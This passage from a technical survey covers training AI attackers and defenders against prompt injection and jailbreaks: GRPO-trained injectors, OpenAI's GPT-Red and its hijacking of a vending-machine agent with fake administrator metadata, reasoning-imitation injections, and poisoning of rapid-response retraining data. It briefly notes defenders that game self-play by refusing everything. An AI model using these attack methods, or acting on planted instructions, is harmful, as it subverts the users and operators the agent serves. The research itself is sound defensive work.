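A search such as TAP starts afresh on every case. Reinforcement learning instead trains one attacker on many cases, after which it can write attacks for new ones cheaply. He and colleagues describe the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as applied to prompt injection:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as making an agent forward an email, and writes a group of candidate injections.
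2. A program places each candidate in the material that the target agent reads, and the agent attempts its user's task.
3. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The developer adjusts the attacker's weights to make above-average candidates more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the candidate's advantage,

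A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of 16 candidates succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Strong defences make successful attacks rare, and training the attacker is hard even when a few succeed. *PISmith* (2026), which presents an attacker of this kind, found that plain GRPO tends to settle on the first few injections that work and stop exploring. If the attacker keeps exploring, failures outnumber successes so heavily that the successes have little effect on training. PISmith adds a bonus that keeps the attacker's wording varied and changes the weight given to successes and failures.

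The attacker can start as a copy of the system it attacks, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model for the role. He and colleagues first give the copy a short round of supervised training on simple, known injections to teach it the required format, then train it with GRPO while the original stays frozen. A copy might also have an advantage if it tends to write the kind of text that the original follows, but showing this would require a comparison with an equally capable attacker built from a different model.

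### Finding a weakness and foreseeing it

An attacker trained in this way finds weaknesses by trying thousands of inputs, so it doesn't need to predict which input will defeat a given model, even if it began as a copy of that model.

At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested how much trial and error helps an attacker in *GPT-Red*. They gave an attacker with fixed weights the same number of queries to a defending model whether it made independent attempts or saw the defender's response to each attempt before writing the next. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw the responses, especially when it had many queries.

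*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests whether a model can predict its own refusals. It has the model predict whether it will refuse a request, gives it the same request in a fresh context, and compares the prediction with the response. It scores the predictions with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell refusal from compliance from a habit of predicting one of them. A model that refuses 95 of 100 requests would be right 95 times by always predicting refusal, but it would miss all five cases in which it complies.

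Predicting which plain requests a model will refuse is different from predicting which attacks will work. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) comes closer to testing the second, by eliciting a model's own account of what would mislead it and comparing prompt edits made with and without that account. A stricter test would have a model rank new attacks by how likely each is to defeat it, then run them all and compare the results with the model's ranking and with one from a second model that has seen the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the second model predicts equally well, the first may be using general knowledge about attacks rather than special access to itself. This is plausible, since *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) predicts susceptibility by comparing how models behave. Accurate predictions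 would save many trials, but the training methods described here don't depend on them.

### Attacker and defender training together

An attacker trained against a frozen target finds only that target's weaknesses. In self-play, the attacker and defender train at the same time, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. The defender minimises the loss that the attacker maximises, as in the objective Mądry and colleagues wrote for image classifiers, but with a learned attacker in place of PGD.

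Self-play can break down if one side finds an easy way to win. A defender that sees only harmful requests can win by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model in both roles and guards against this by having the attacker also rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious. The defender loses reward if it refuses them. The defender can also improve so quickly that the attacker never succeeds and has nothing to learn from, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance.

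OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to build GPT-Red, an attacker that it keeps for internal use. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. In each round, GPT-Red gets a goal and one place to write, such as an email body, a search result or a file. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them. The defender then continues its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task. Automatic checks give GPT-Red zero reward if its final attack goes beyond what a real attacker could change.

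In early runs against a single defender, the attacker often ended up repeating a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders, including some highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one test with nine defenders, attacks found against one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained by self-play became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against attackers with fixed weights.

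GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition that GPT-Red had not trained on. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Training accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5 without the extra training roughly matched the human rate when it wrote a single attack, and did considerably better when it could test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

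In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used fake metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

### What the laboratories gained

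Like Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5, OpenAI now uses automatic attackers when developing its models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. Predecessors of GPT-Red then supplied attacks for every production model starting with GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3, according to the company's post. GPT-Red itself supplied them for GPT-5.6.

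Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of attack that they had kept out of its training:

- They trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half.
- They held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agents that write software.
- They had GPT-Red attack the finished model in the competition scenarios, with the chance to test and revise drafts.
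- They replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition.

On the held-out attacks, datasets and software tasks, the model's success rate as a defender rose above 50% and reached 89% at best. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, and none of the human attacks worked. Attacks in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning had defeated GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time, but GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9% of them. OpenAI also reports that ordinary capabilities did not decline and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

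The best-known figure, a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those that arrive in the user's own message), is the weakest evidence about unseen attacks, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The held-out software tasks are a better test of transfer at degree 3, a change in what the attacker controls. The human attacks were new to the model but fixed in advance. GPT-Red adjusted its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its weights came from training against earlier models, and an attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might do better. As with Gemini, the comparison is between different generations of model, so it can't isolate the effect of training on the attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved.

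### When more successes give a weaker defence

He et al. tested whether a developer choosing between two automatic attackers should take the one that succeeds more often. They compared PISmith with RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that also uses GRPO. Both attacked the same undefended agents on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. They then trained one copy of each agent on PISmith's successful injections and another on RL-Hammer's, and attacked the trained copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark.

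Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, their success rates were much closer, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks an attacker could hijack after training, using the most successful of three attacks that were not part of the training.

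| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

The attacker with more successes led to the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. On Llama, PISmith had also succeeded only slightly more often than the other attacker. The claim that more successes can make a defence worse therefore depends largely on the top row.

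If the 19 and the 11 came from independent samples of 40 tasks, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of

√(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/40) ≈ 0.108

where 0.375 is the combined rate of 30 in 80. The difference is then about 1.85 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

But both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so the samples were not independent, and the comparison depends on how many tasks the agents differed on. If all 11 tasks that defeated one agent also defeated the other, the agents differed on eight tasks, and all eight went against PISmith. Chance would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If no task defeated both, they differed on 30 tasks, with 19 going against PISmith and 11 in its favour, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. The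 totals don't show which case is closer to the truth. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that a second training run on the same attacks would have produced a different agent.

The 40 tasks aren't typical either, because He and colleagues chose ones where simple injections had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore measure performance at known weak points. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that PISmith reached about twice as many practice tasks on Qwen3-4B but neither training method turned this into a clear gain in robustness.

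### Mode collapse

He and colleagues think the extra successes were mostly repeats. Rewarding an attacker for every success gives it no incentive to find a second strategy once one works across many tasks. It may converge on a few kinds of output, which is called mode collapse. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may then learn to resist that trick and little else. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also notes that automatic red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

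PISmith and RL-Hammer both discourage the attacker from repeating itself, but their measures act on wording rather than strategy. PISmith reduces its bonus for varied wording once the attacker succeeds often enough, which is just when it has found a working strategy. RL-Hammer can reward injections for sharing few words or for being far apart in a numerical representation of their text. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences while keeping the same strategy.

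To measure variety of strategy, He and colleagues adapted a method that Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, had developed for jailbreaks. A language model reads each successful injection and describes, without the details of the task, how it diverts the agent. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, x. The method then looks for a small dictionary of basic strategies, also written as lists of numbers, from which it can rebuild all the descriptions:

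minimise ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

- X contains the descriptions, one per column.
- D is the dictionary, which in PIPETTE has 32 columns, one for each basic strategy.
- Γ states how much of each basic strategy goes into each description.
- α sets the penalty on the total size of the entries in Γ. A higher penalty makes each description use fewer strategies.

A language model then names each basic strategy. One is to pretend that the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's own workflow. A single injection can combine both.

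To judge whether the dictionary covers a new attack, the method finds the basic strategies that best rebuild the attack's description and passes the top five to another language model. That model rates from 1 to 5 how completely these strategies explain the attack. The Explainability Score (ES) is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues built dictionaries from everything each attacker had found up to successive points in its training. They then measured how well each dictionary explained ChatInject, a set of injections that imitate the chat format. The score for RL-Hammer's dictionaries levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. The score for PISmith's dictionaries stayed flat or fell after the first two points.

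The score should not have fallen if it measured only coverage, because each collection contained all the earlier injections and so could not have had fewer strategies. He and colleagues suggest that repeats may have come to dominate the dictionary, whose size is limited. The score would then depend on how common each strategy is as well as on whether it is present, which is different from coverage. Frequency may still matter for training, because an agent that meets a strategy three times in 7,000 examples may not learn to resist it. The researchers had not checked the ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

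### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker receives an additional reward for success by unfamiliar means:

coverage reward = S × (1 − ES)

S is 1 if the injection works and 0 otherwise, so nonsense earns nothing however unusual it is. A working injection that the dictionary explains fully earns nothing extra, while one with an ES of 0.25 earns 0.75. PIPETTE compares each kind of reward with the group's average separately before combining them, because the all-or-nothing reward for success could otherwise outweigh the finer differences in coverage.

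The dictionary has to change during training, because otherwise the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy forever. It also has to keep old attacks, or the attacker could return to them and earn the reward again. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the earlier descriptions and adding new ones only if their ES is below 0.5.

This attacker's dictionaries explained the ChatInject attacks better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Agents trained on its injections were also harder to hijack. Attackers succeeded on 8, 1, 4 and 2 of the 40 tasks in each of the four settings, in the order of the table above. That is a total of 15 out of 160, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith.

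The result fits the explanation based on strategy, but PIPETTE's attacker differed in other ways. It practised on twelve tasks per step, while the other two practised on four. Over 250 steps, it practised on each of the 560 tasks about five times, compared with fewer than two for the others. It also had the highest success rate during practice (70.54% of tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama) and the largest collection. Since it also produced a better defence, a high success rate during practice does not in itself harm the defence. To isolate the new reward's effect, researchers would have to train the same attacker on the same tasks with and without that reward, and cut the resulting collections to the same size.

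### Training the agent to carry on

PIPETTE's second half trains the agent on the collected injections. A short supervised stage teaches the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains any instructions and whether each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent both for the outcome, as described earlier, and for making these checks properly.

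Because the outcome reward is so coarse, PIPETTE adds feedback on each token. During training the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The same model therefore scores every token the agent wrote in two situations, once after a note to ignore the injection (z⁺) and once after a note to obey it (z⁻):

r(y) = log [ π(y | H′, z⁺) / π(y | H′, z⁻) ]

Here y is the token and H′ is everything the agent has seen, including the injection. A token with probability 0.6 after the first note and 0.1 after the second scores about 1.8, and training encourages it. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is about −1.8. Both notes quote the injection in the same format, so the format's effects should largely cancel out. The agent gets neither note when it is in use.

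The table shows what each part added for Qwen3-4B under the ChatInject attacks. All three trained versions used the injections that PIPETTE's attacker found.

| Training | Attack success | User's task finished under attack | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
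| With feedback on tokens as well | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The plain reward already provided most of the protection. The additions mainly helped the agent finish its work. There were 97 clean tasks, so the rise in the last column from 61.86% to 64.95% is three tasks. That is good evidence against a large loss of benign utility, but not good evidence of an improvement. On the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, the share of clean tasks finished fell from 93.81% to 92.78%.

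A detector can match this resistance, but the agent then finishes fewer tasks. PromptGuard, which discards any material it flags, kept ChatInject's success rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.24%. The discarded material often contained what the user needed, and the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks under that attack.

### PIPETTE under adaptive attack

Two of the three test attacks, TAP and a genetic search that mutates earlier attempts, were automatic searches. The table shows how PIPETTE and other trained defences performed against them on the same 40 tasks. SecOPD trains an agent to respond to material containing an injection the way a teacher model responds to the clean version.

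| Agent | Search | Undefended | Other defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 7.5% | 2.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 40.0% | 15.0% (SecOPD) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 50.0% | – | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Genetic | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

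The reductions on the two larger models are too big to be due to chance in a small sample. On Llama, the undefended agent was so hard to hijack that there was little to improve, perhaps because it often failed at complicated tasks of any kind. Even the 0% comes from only 40 tasks, so the true rate could be about 7%. On Qwen3.6-27B, the training lowered the share of users' tasks finished during attacks from 97.5% to 87.5% under TAP and 90.0% under the genetic search.

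These attackers were fairly weak. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, and its standard instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works, so the searches adapted to the agent's responses but not to the design of its defence. The genetic search hijacked Meta SecAlign on 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it. The agents and tasks in the two tests may not be comparable, but the gap is wide enough to make the PIPETTE figures poor estimates of what a determined attacker could do. Such an attacker might search for an injection that passes the agent's two checks by making the planted goal look like something the user authorised.

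The practice and test benchmarks were also related. They had no tasks in common, but they shared general tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals were similar. Whatever the exact rates, a large count of successful attacks may consist mostly of copies, so Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends that anyone buying an agent ask how many distinct techniques its developer tested and how the agent fared against hundreds of attempts.

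### Whether new jailbreaks are old ones recombined

PIPETTE's dictionary is useful only if unseen attacks draw on strategies that a red-teamer can find beforehand. Dabas and colleagues argue that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier attacks. They extracted skills from 32 attack papers published over two years, compressed them into a dictionary, and tested it on attacks left out of it. Combinations of a few earlier skills explained these attacks well, and the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

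They then trained language models on varied combinations of skills, whereas earlier methods had used individual attacks. They report that this substantially improved robustness to unseen jailbreaks, including some that took several turns of conversation, while over-refusal stayed low. Both the range of skills covered and the amount of data mattered.

If the claim is right, a defender faces a limited number of skills but a very large number of attacks. A dictionary of 32 skills allows 496 pairs and 4,960 sets of three, and each can be worded in many ways. No developer could train on every attack, so the method works only if a model trained on some combinations also resists others.

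The evidence from explanations is weaker than the evidence from training, because a description can make almost any attack look familiar. In PIPETTE's version of the score, a language model splits an attack into components, counts the critical ones double, and checks each against the dictionary. If an attack has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary lacks one of the critical ones, the matched share is 3/5, which earns a rating of 2. The rules deduct a point for the missing critical component, so the ES is 0. If the model describes that component more broadly, say as "gaining the target's trust", it may find a match. The rating then becomes 5 and the ES rises to 1, though the attack hasn't changed.

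Larger dictionaries should also explain more attacks whether or not the hypothesis is true, because they offer more to match. To control for this, researchers could score the same attacks against a dictionary of equal size built from ordinary persuasive writing, or include attacks that experts had independently judged to be new in kind. Human raters who don't know which attacks came later could check the matches. Some attacks would still be hard to assess. For example, a string of odd tokens found by GCG may have no strategy that a reader can describe, so any account of how it works would be a guess.

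It is better to judge whether an attack is new by whether a model resists it. If training on the old skills protects a model against a later attack, that attack was not new in the sense that matters to a defender, however anyone describes it. Dabas and colleagues' training results are evidence of this kind, though more varied data might help even if the dictionary had identified the wrong skills. Training on the same skills one at a time, with the same number of examples, would show how much combining them contributes.

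GPT-Red discovered an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning, and it shows how far the two criteria can diverge. Broadly, the attack impersonates a trusted source, which is among the oldest tricks in prompt injection. Yet it defeated GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time, and that model already had substantial training to resist planted instructions.

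## Retraining as new attacks appear

People will find new attacks once a system is in use, however varied the attacks it was trained on. As part of maintaining the system, the developer can retrain it whenever a new attack appears.

### The cycle

One round has five steps:

1. Notice the attack, through monitoring, a bug bounty or a published paper.
2. Collect examples of it and generate variants.
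3. Retrain the detector or the system on these, mixed with older attacks and ordinary inputs.
4. Check that the new version resists the new attack, still resists the old ones and has kept its benign utility.
5. Deploy the new version and go on monitoring.

The system is exposed from the attack's first use until the fifth step, so speed matters as well as the final result. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, include speed in their definition of success. They limit the model's error under all known attacks, but allow a looser limit for a fixed grace period after each new attack appears. A method that takes longer than the grace period to retrain the model fails, even if the final model is excellent.

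Repeated retraining is most valuable if it converges, so that new attacks become rarer or harder to find. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who prepare only for each other's latest move cycle forever. If each player instead chooses the best reply to the mix of all the opponent's past moves, the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, a mix that no opponent can exploit. This procedure, called fictitious play, converges in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as both sides always find the best reply. A developer has no such guarantee, because the search for attacks may miss the best one and the network may learn too narrow a defence from the attacks that are found.

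### Three rounds on a story filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test with language models, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They wanted the classifier to almost never miss an injury.

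Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary story excerpts, then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got a low injury score from the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. The three rounds added 18,910 examples. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary excerpts, so every classifier trained on 166,210 passages.

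The table shows how long contractors needed, on average, to find one passage that fooled the classifier, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attackers' method | Before the three rounds | After the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Retraining did not worsen performance on non-adversarial text. On about 100,000 fresh excerpts, the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries. Both also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts, which was tolerable here because the story generator could produce replacements.

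Doubling the time attackers needed is a real gain, but one person could still defeat the classifier in half an hour, which is far from the original goal. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and three rounds of training had not fixed them. The contractors also tended to submit borderline cases, such as injuries that the text only implied, while researchers using the tool themselves could still find passages with direct injuries that fooled the classifier. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style.

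Ziegler and colleagues used a small classifier of 304 million parameters and failed to train a language model to write attacks. Developers have since used larger classifiers and trained language models to write attacks. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours on a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, without finding a universal jailbreak, although finding one is harder than getting a single bad sentence past a filter.

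### Nine rounds of Go

Retraining should converge more easily in Go, because the attacker can only make legal moves, the best programs play far better than any human, and the program's goal is to win whether or not it is under attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo, a program that an earlier adversary had beaten in 97% of games.

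That adversary used a cyclic attack, in which KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group and KataGo fails to detect that the whole ring is about to be captured. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this attack and can also learn to use it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers carried it out by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

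KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games started from hand-written positions containing such rings. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. For the third defence, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network that KataGo uses.

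The researchers then trained new attackers against each finished program. The attackers could query the program's network but had no access to its weights. Only the 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
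|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, the loop's last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
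| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was a new strategy, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rules then forbid the recapture its play relied on. The other attackers found new versions of the old trap, with rings of different sizes or different stones inside them. A person would hardly notice these differences, but the defended programs had to learn each version almost from scratch.

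The nine-round program still beat all the previous attackers in the loop, because its training data included games from every round. It was also harder to beat when it searched more deeply, as the 4% figure shows. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, but further training barely helped it at 4,096 visits.

The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the programs they had trained to beat, so the loop appeared to be converging. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat those programs too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, and that the programs had not become especially robust in those rounds. A developer who stops retraining when attacks stop working can likewise mistake a poorly trained attacker for a robust program.

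Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, so nine rounds produced only nine attackers, all of which used cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, and they suggest latent adversarial training as a way to generate them with less compute. Researchers have since applied that method to language models, and OpenAI has trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. Both approaches improved robustness, but neither has produced a system that new attacks cannot beat. The Go results cover KataGo only up to May 2024.

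### Why a model forgets old attacks

The Go program kept its old skills because it kept training against old attackers. A developer who is short of time may instead fine-tune a model on the new attack alone. The training loss then measures only errors under that attack, so it doesn't penalise weight changes that weaken the model's defences against earlier attacks.

Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L2 changes, then introduced warping, L∞ changes and recolouring, one at a time. Fine-tuning on warping alone reduced the classifier's accuracy under the L2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. Fine-tuning on L∞ changes alone then raised L2 accuracy again, since the two attacks are related, but reduced accuracy under warping from 54.5% to 11.2%.

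Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's scores for the different classes:

loss = L(h(x′), y) + λ × max over x″ in C(x) of ‖h(x″) − h(x)‖

- h(x) is the list of class scores for the clean picture x.
- x′ is the attacked picture used for ordinary adversarial training, and y is its correct label.
- C(x) contains every version of the picture that the current attack permits.
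- λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If a clean picture has scores of (3, 0) and the attack can move them at most to (2, 1), the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. With λ = 0.5, this adds 0.71 to the loss. Variation regularisation, described earlier, is similar but measures the distance between two altered pictures instead of between an altered picture and the clean one.

A bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks explains why this might reduce forgetting:

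L₁ − L₂ ≤ M × (D₁ + D₂) + sampling error

D₁ and D₂ are the greatest distances that the first and second attacks can move the scores from their clean values, averaged over pictures, and M is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Each attack's loss differs from the clean loss by at most M times that attack's distance, so the two attacks' losses differ by at most M(D₁ + D₂). Unlike the bound for variation regularisation, this one doesn't require one attack's perturbation set to contain the other's. However, training on one attack directly reduces only that attack's distance, and experiments are needed to find out whether the other distance also falls.

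The table shows accuracy after all four attacks had appeared. The last column counts only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly under every attack. For methods with the penalty, the researchers used it from the first round of training onwards.

| Updating method | Clean | L2 | Warping | L∞ | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
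| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| One known attack per batch | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| Worst known attack for each picture | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

Training on old attacks helped more than the penalty did. A classifier trained with the penalty but only on the newest attack ended with 19.2%, while one that also trained on old attacks, without the penalty, reached 29.4%. Combining the two gave 34.9%, slightly less than the 36.0% from running every known attack on every picture. The combination was faster to update for a new attack, with its last update taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. Over the whole sequence, however, both methods took about 27 hours, because the penalty doubled the length of the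 initial training.

The penalty also gave some protection against attacks not yet used in training. After training on L2 changes alone, accuracy under warping was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. This is robustness transfer at degree 3, a change in the perturbation set, and it leaves the system less exposed while the developer prepares an update. But in a broader test with a weaker penalty, where the attacker could choose among twelve attacks, an L2-trained classifier's accuracy was 5.9% with the penalty and 0.1% without it. On two other image datasets, retraining from scratch on all the known attacks gave better results than updating.

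### Responding to a single jailbreak

For language models, the detector is usually the quickest part to update. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a developer can learn from one successful jailbreak. They assumed that no check could recognise a harmful answer in time to stop it, but that a slow check could recognise it after the user had received it.

A language model then reads the jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes up to 1,000 variants that ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation. Unlike automatic red-teaming, which looks for new attacks, it aims for close variants of a known one. The developer fine-tunes an input classifier on these variants and on ordinary requests, and sets the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

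Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three language models. After one example of each strategy, the updated classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% for altered forms, such as a request in a different encoding. Much of the reduction came from training on the variants. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier had trained only on copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Filters that searched for text patterns also learned quickly from one example but did much worse on the altered forms.

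Refusals of ordinary requests rose very little. Peng and colleagues note that the classifier had trained on requests from the same collection they used to measure this, which probably kept the increase small. The altered attacks kept their underlying strategy, so the test falls short of degree 4, and nobody revised them to get past the updated classifier. A jailbreak that also gets past the slow check would never enter the retraining cycle. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer can intervene before much harm is done, but the update comes too late if a single answer is dangerous.

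Later work strengthens the case for updating safeguards. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed safeguards against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds up a store of strategies. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with no safeguard, 97.9% with one and 93.4% with the other. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a detector that keeps learning after deployment, needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against each new wave of jailbreaks, while its performance on familiar prompts stayed within 0.4%. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) stores detected jailbreaks and fine-tunes the language model itself to refuse them. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains its detector against an attacker that also evolves, and reports catching an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine benchmarks, though the benchmarks themselves are fixed.

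The cycle also gives attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* shows that an attacker can hide a prompt injection in a jailbreak that makes the model writing the variants produce corrupted training data. The retrained classifier may then block harmless requests that share a feature the attacker chose, such as a keyword, or let certain jailbreaks through. Developers therefore need to check the generated data before training on it, and to test each new classifier on many kinds of ordinary requests. *Rapid Poison* states that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its production safeguards.

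### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer who has recorded many successful attacks can estimate how likely the next one is to use a new strategy. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. It needs only two numbers:

probability of a new strategy ≈ strategies seen exactly once / attacks recorded

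If 500 successful attacks include 15 strategies that appear exactly once, the estimate is 15/500, or 3%.

To see why, set aside each of the 500 attacks in turn and treat it as the next to arrive. Its strategy would be new to someone who had seen the other 499 only if it appears nowhere else in the record. That is true of 15 attacks out of 500. The algebra gives the same answer. If strategy i has probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n attacks is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all strategies and dividing by n gives

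Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

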